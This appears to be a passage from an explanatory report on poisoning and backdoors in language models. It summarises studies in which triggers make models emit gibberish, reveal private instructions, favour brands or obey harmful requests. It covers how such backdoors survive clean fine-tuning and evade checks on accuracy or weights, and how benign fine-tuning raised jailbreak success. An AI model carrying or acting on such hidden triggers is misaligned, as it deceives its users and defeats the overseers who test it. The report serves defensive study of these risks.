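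Early experiments gave conflicting answers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted two backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove them. The backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned privately before answering. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the team planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which may not realistically simulate poisoned pretraining.

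Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to act as assistants. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the clean training. Two of these used a trigger, one to make the model write gibberish and the other to make it repeat its private instructions. The third made the model favour a chosen product or a false fact without any trigger.

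The gibberish attack survived safety training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but the fourth attack, a trigger for obeying harmful requests, didn't. That trigger often made the answers incoherent, so the researchers suspect their models weren't capable enough to learn the full behaviour.

Newer studies disagree about whether larger models retain more of the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues inserted claims that one brand was better than its rival into the pretraining data of five small models. After clean instruction training, the larger models kept less of the bias. Hu and colleagues found that larger versions of their agent kept more of the backdoor. The stronger of the agent's triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. After all the clean training, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with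 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, again with 32 attempts at each prompt.

Findings about backdoors planted after pretraining conflict in a similar way. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares simple backdoors with one designed to survive further training. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned shop agent on clean tasks with reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate on those tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%. The table shows how much of the poison's effect remained in each case.

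| Poison | Later clean training | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand claims in pretraining, 1.3 billion parameters (Graf and colleagues) | Instruction training | 19.0 points of bias | 2.6 points of bias |
| Agent backdoor in pretraining, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | Preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.0% success | 92.7% success |
| Simple backdoor in a 1-billion-parameter Llama (Cui and colleagues) | Two rounds of fine-tuning | 87% success | 2% success |
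| Backdoor designed to last, same Llama model (Cui and colleagues) | Two rounds of fine-tuning | 100% success | 100% success |
| Shop agent's backdoor (Boisvert and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% success | 99.6% success |

One likely reason for the first two results is that Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger and affected answers to ordinary questions, which instruction training also changes. Hu and colleagues' trigger seldom appears in clean data, so later training is unlikely to change the model's response to it. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both attacks on the same models, and it doesn't account for the simple backdoor that faded in Llama.

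The form of the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues' backdoor reached 92.7% when the documents stated the harmful rule as a fact, but only 3.2% when they showed an assistant following it. They suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of conversation but leaves a false belief intact.

Developers can accidentally preserve a backdoor when they mix older examples into new training, which they often do so that a model keeps its earlier skills. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, the lasting backdoor stayed at 100% with the older examples, even though those examples were clean, and fell to 67% without them.

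### What a fine-tune inherits

A fine-tuned model is exposed to attacks on its base model as well as on its own fine-tuning data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its developer's private instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on clean data for a different task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given a new owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

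The two risks can be combined in a simple formula. Let b be the chance that the base model contains a backdoor, s the chance that such a backdoor survives fine-tuning, and f the chance that poison in the new data plants another. If the two sources are independent, the chance that the finished model has at least one backdoor is

1 − (1 − b × s)(1 − f)

If b is 1%, s is 50% and f is 2%, the result is about 2.5%, roughly the inherited 0.5% plus the new 2%. With the same b and s, the fine-tuned model would be safer than its base only if f were below about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

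Testing the base model before fine-tuning may give false reassurance. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining because the model hadn't learned the format in which agents receive requests. It began to work after clean instruction training taught the model that format. Comparing the fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's wouldn't help much either, since both contain the inherited backdoor.

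Inheritance also weakens the argument that attacks on specialist models have limited reach. An attacker who poisons a popular open medical model could affect every hospital that builds on it, even if each hospital keeps its own records private.

### Weaker safeguards without an attacker

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with the data. Pandey, Simko and colleagues measured this in *Accidental Vulnerability*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets, one at a time. They then ran three automated jailbreaks, which search for wording that gets a model to obey a harmful request.

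| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Legal | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 61.7% |

The increases from ordinary specialist data are small. The published rates are all consistent with 80 prompts per jailbreak. If that is the number used, the legal model failed 52 times in 240 attempts and the original model failed 45 times, a difference that chance could explain. The increases from the harmful datasets are much too large to be due to chance. Scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed with the specialist data and fell by at most 1.5 points with the harmful data.

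Pandey and colleagues also linked weaker safeguards to features of the data, such as toxic language. They studied only six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, so this is weak evidence about which ordinary datasets are risky. They didn't test medical or financial data.

For a hospital, a rise from 19% to 22% after fine-tuning wouldn't be evidence of tampering. A rise to 40% would justify an investigation, although an untampered dataset with many harmful requests and answers might cause the same rise. A result that stayed at 19% wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

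A better baseline would be a second copy of the same base model, fine-tuned with the same settings on a similar number of trusted records. If only the model trained on the vendor's data becomes much easier to jailbreak, the hospital has good reason to examine that data, whether the cause is an attacker or a careless choice of examples.
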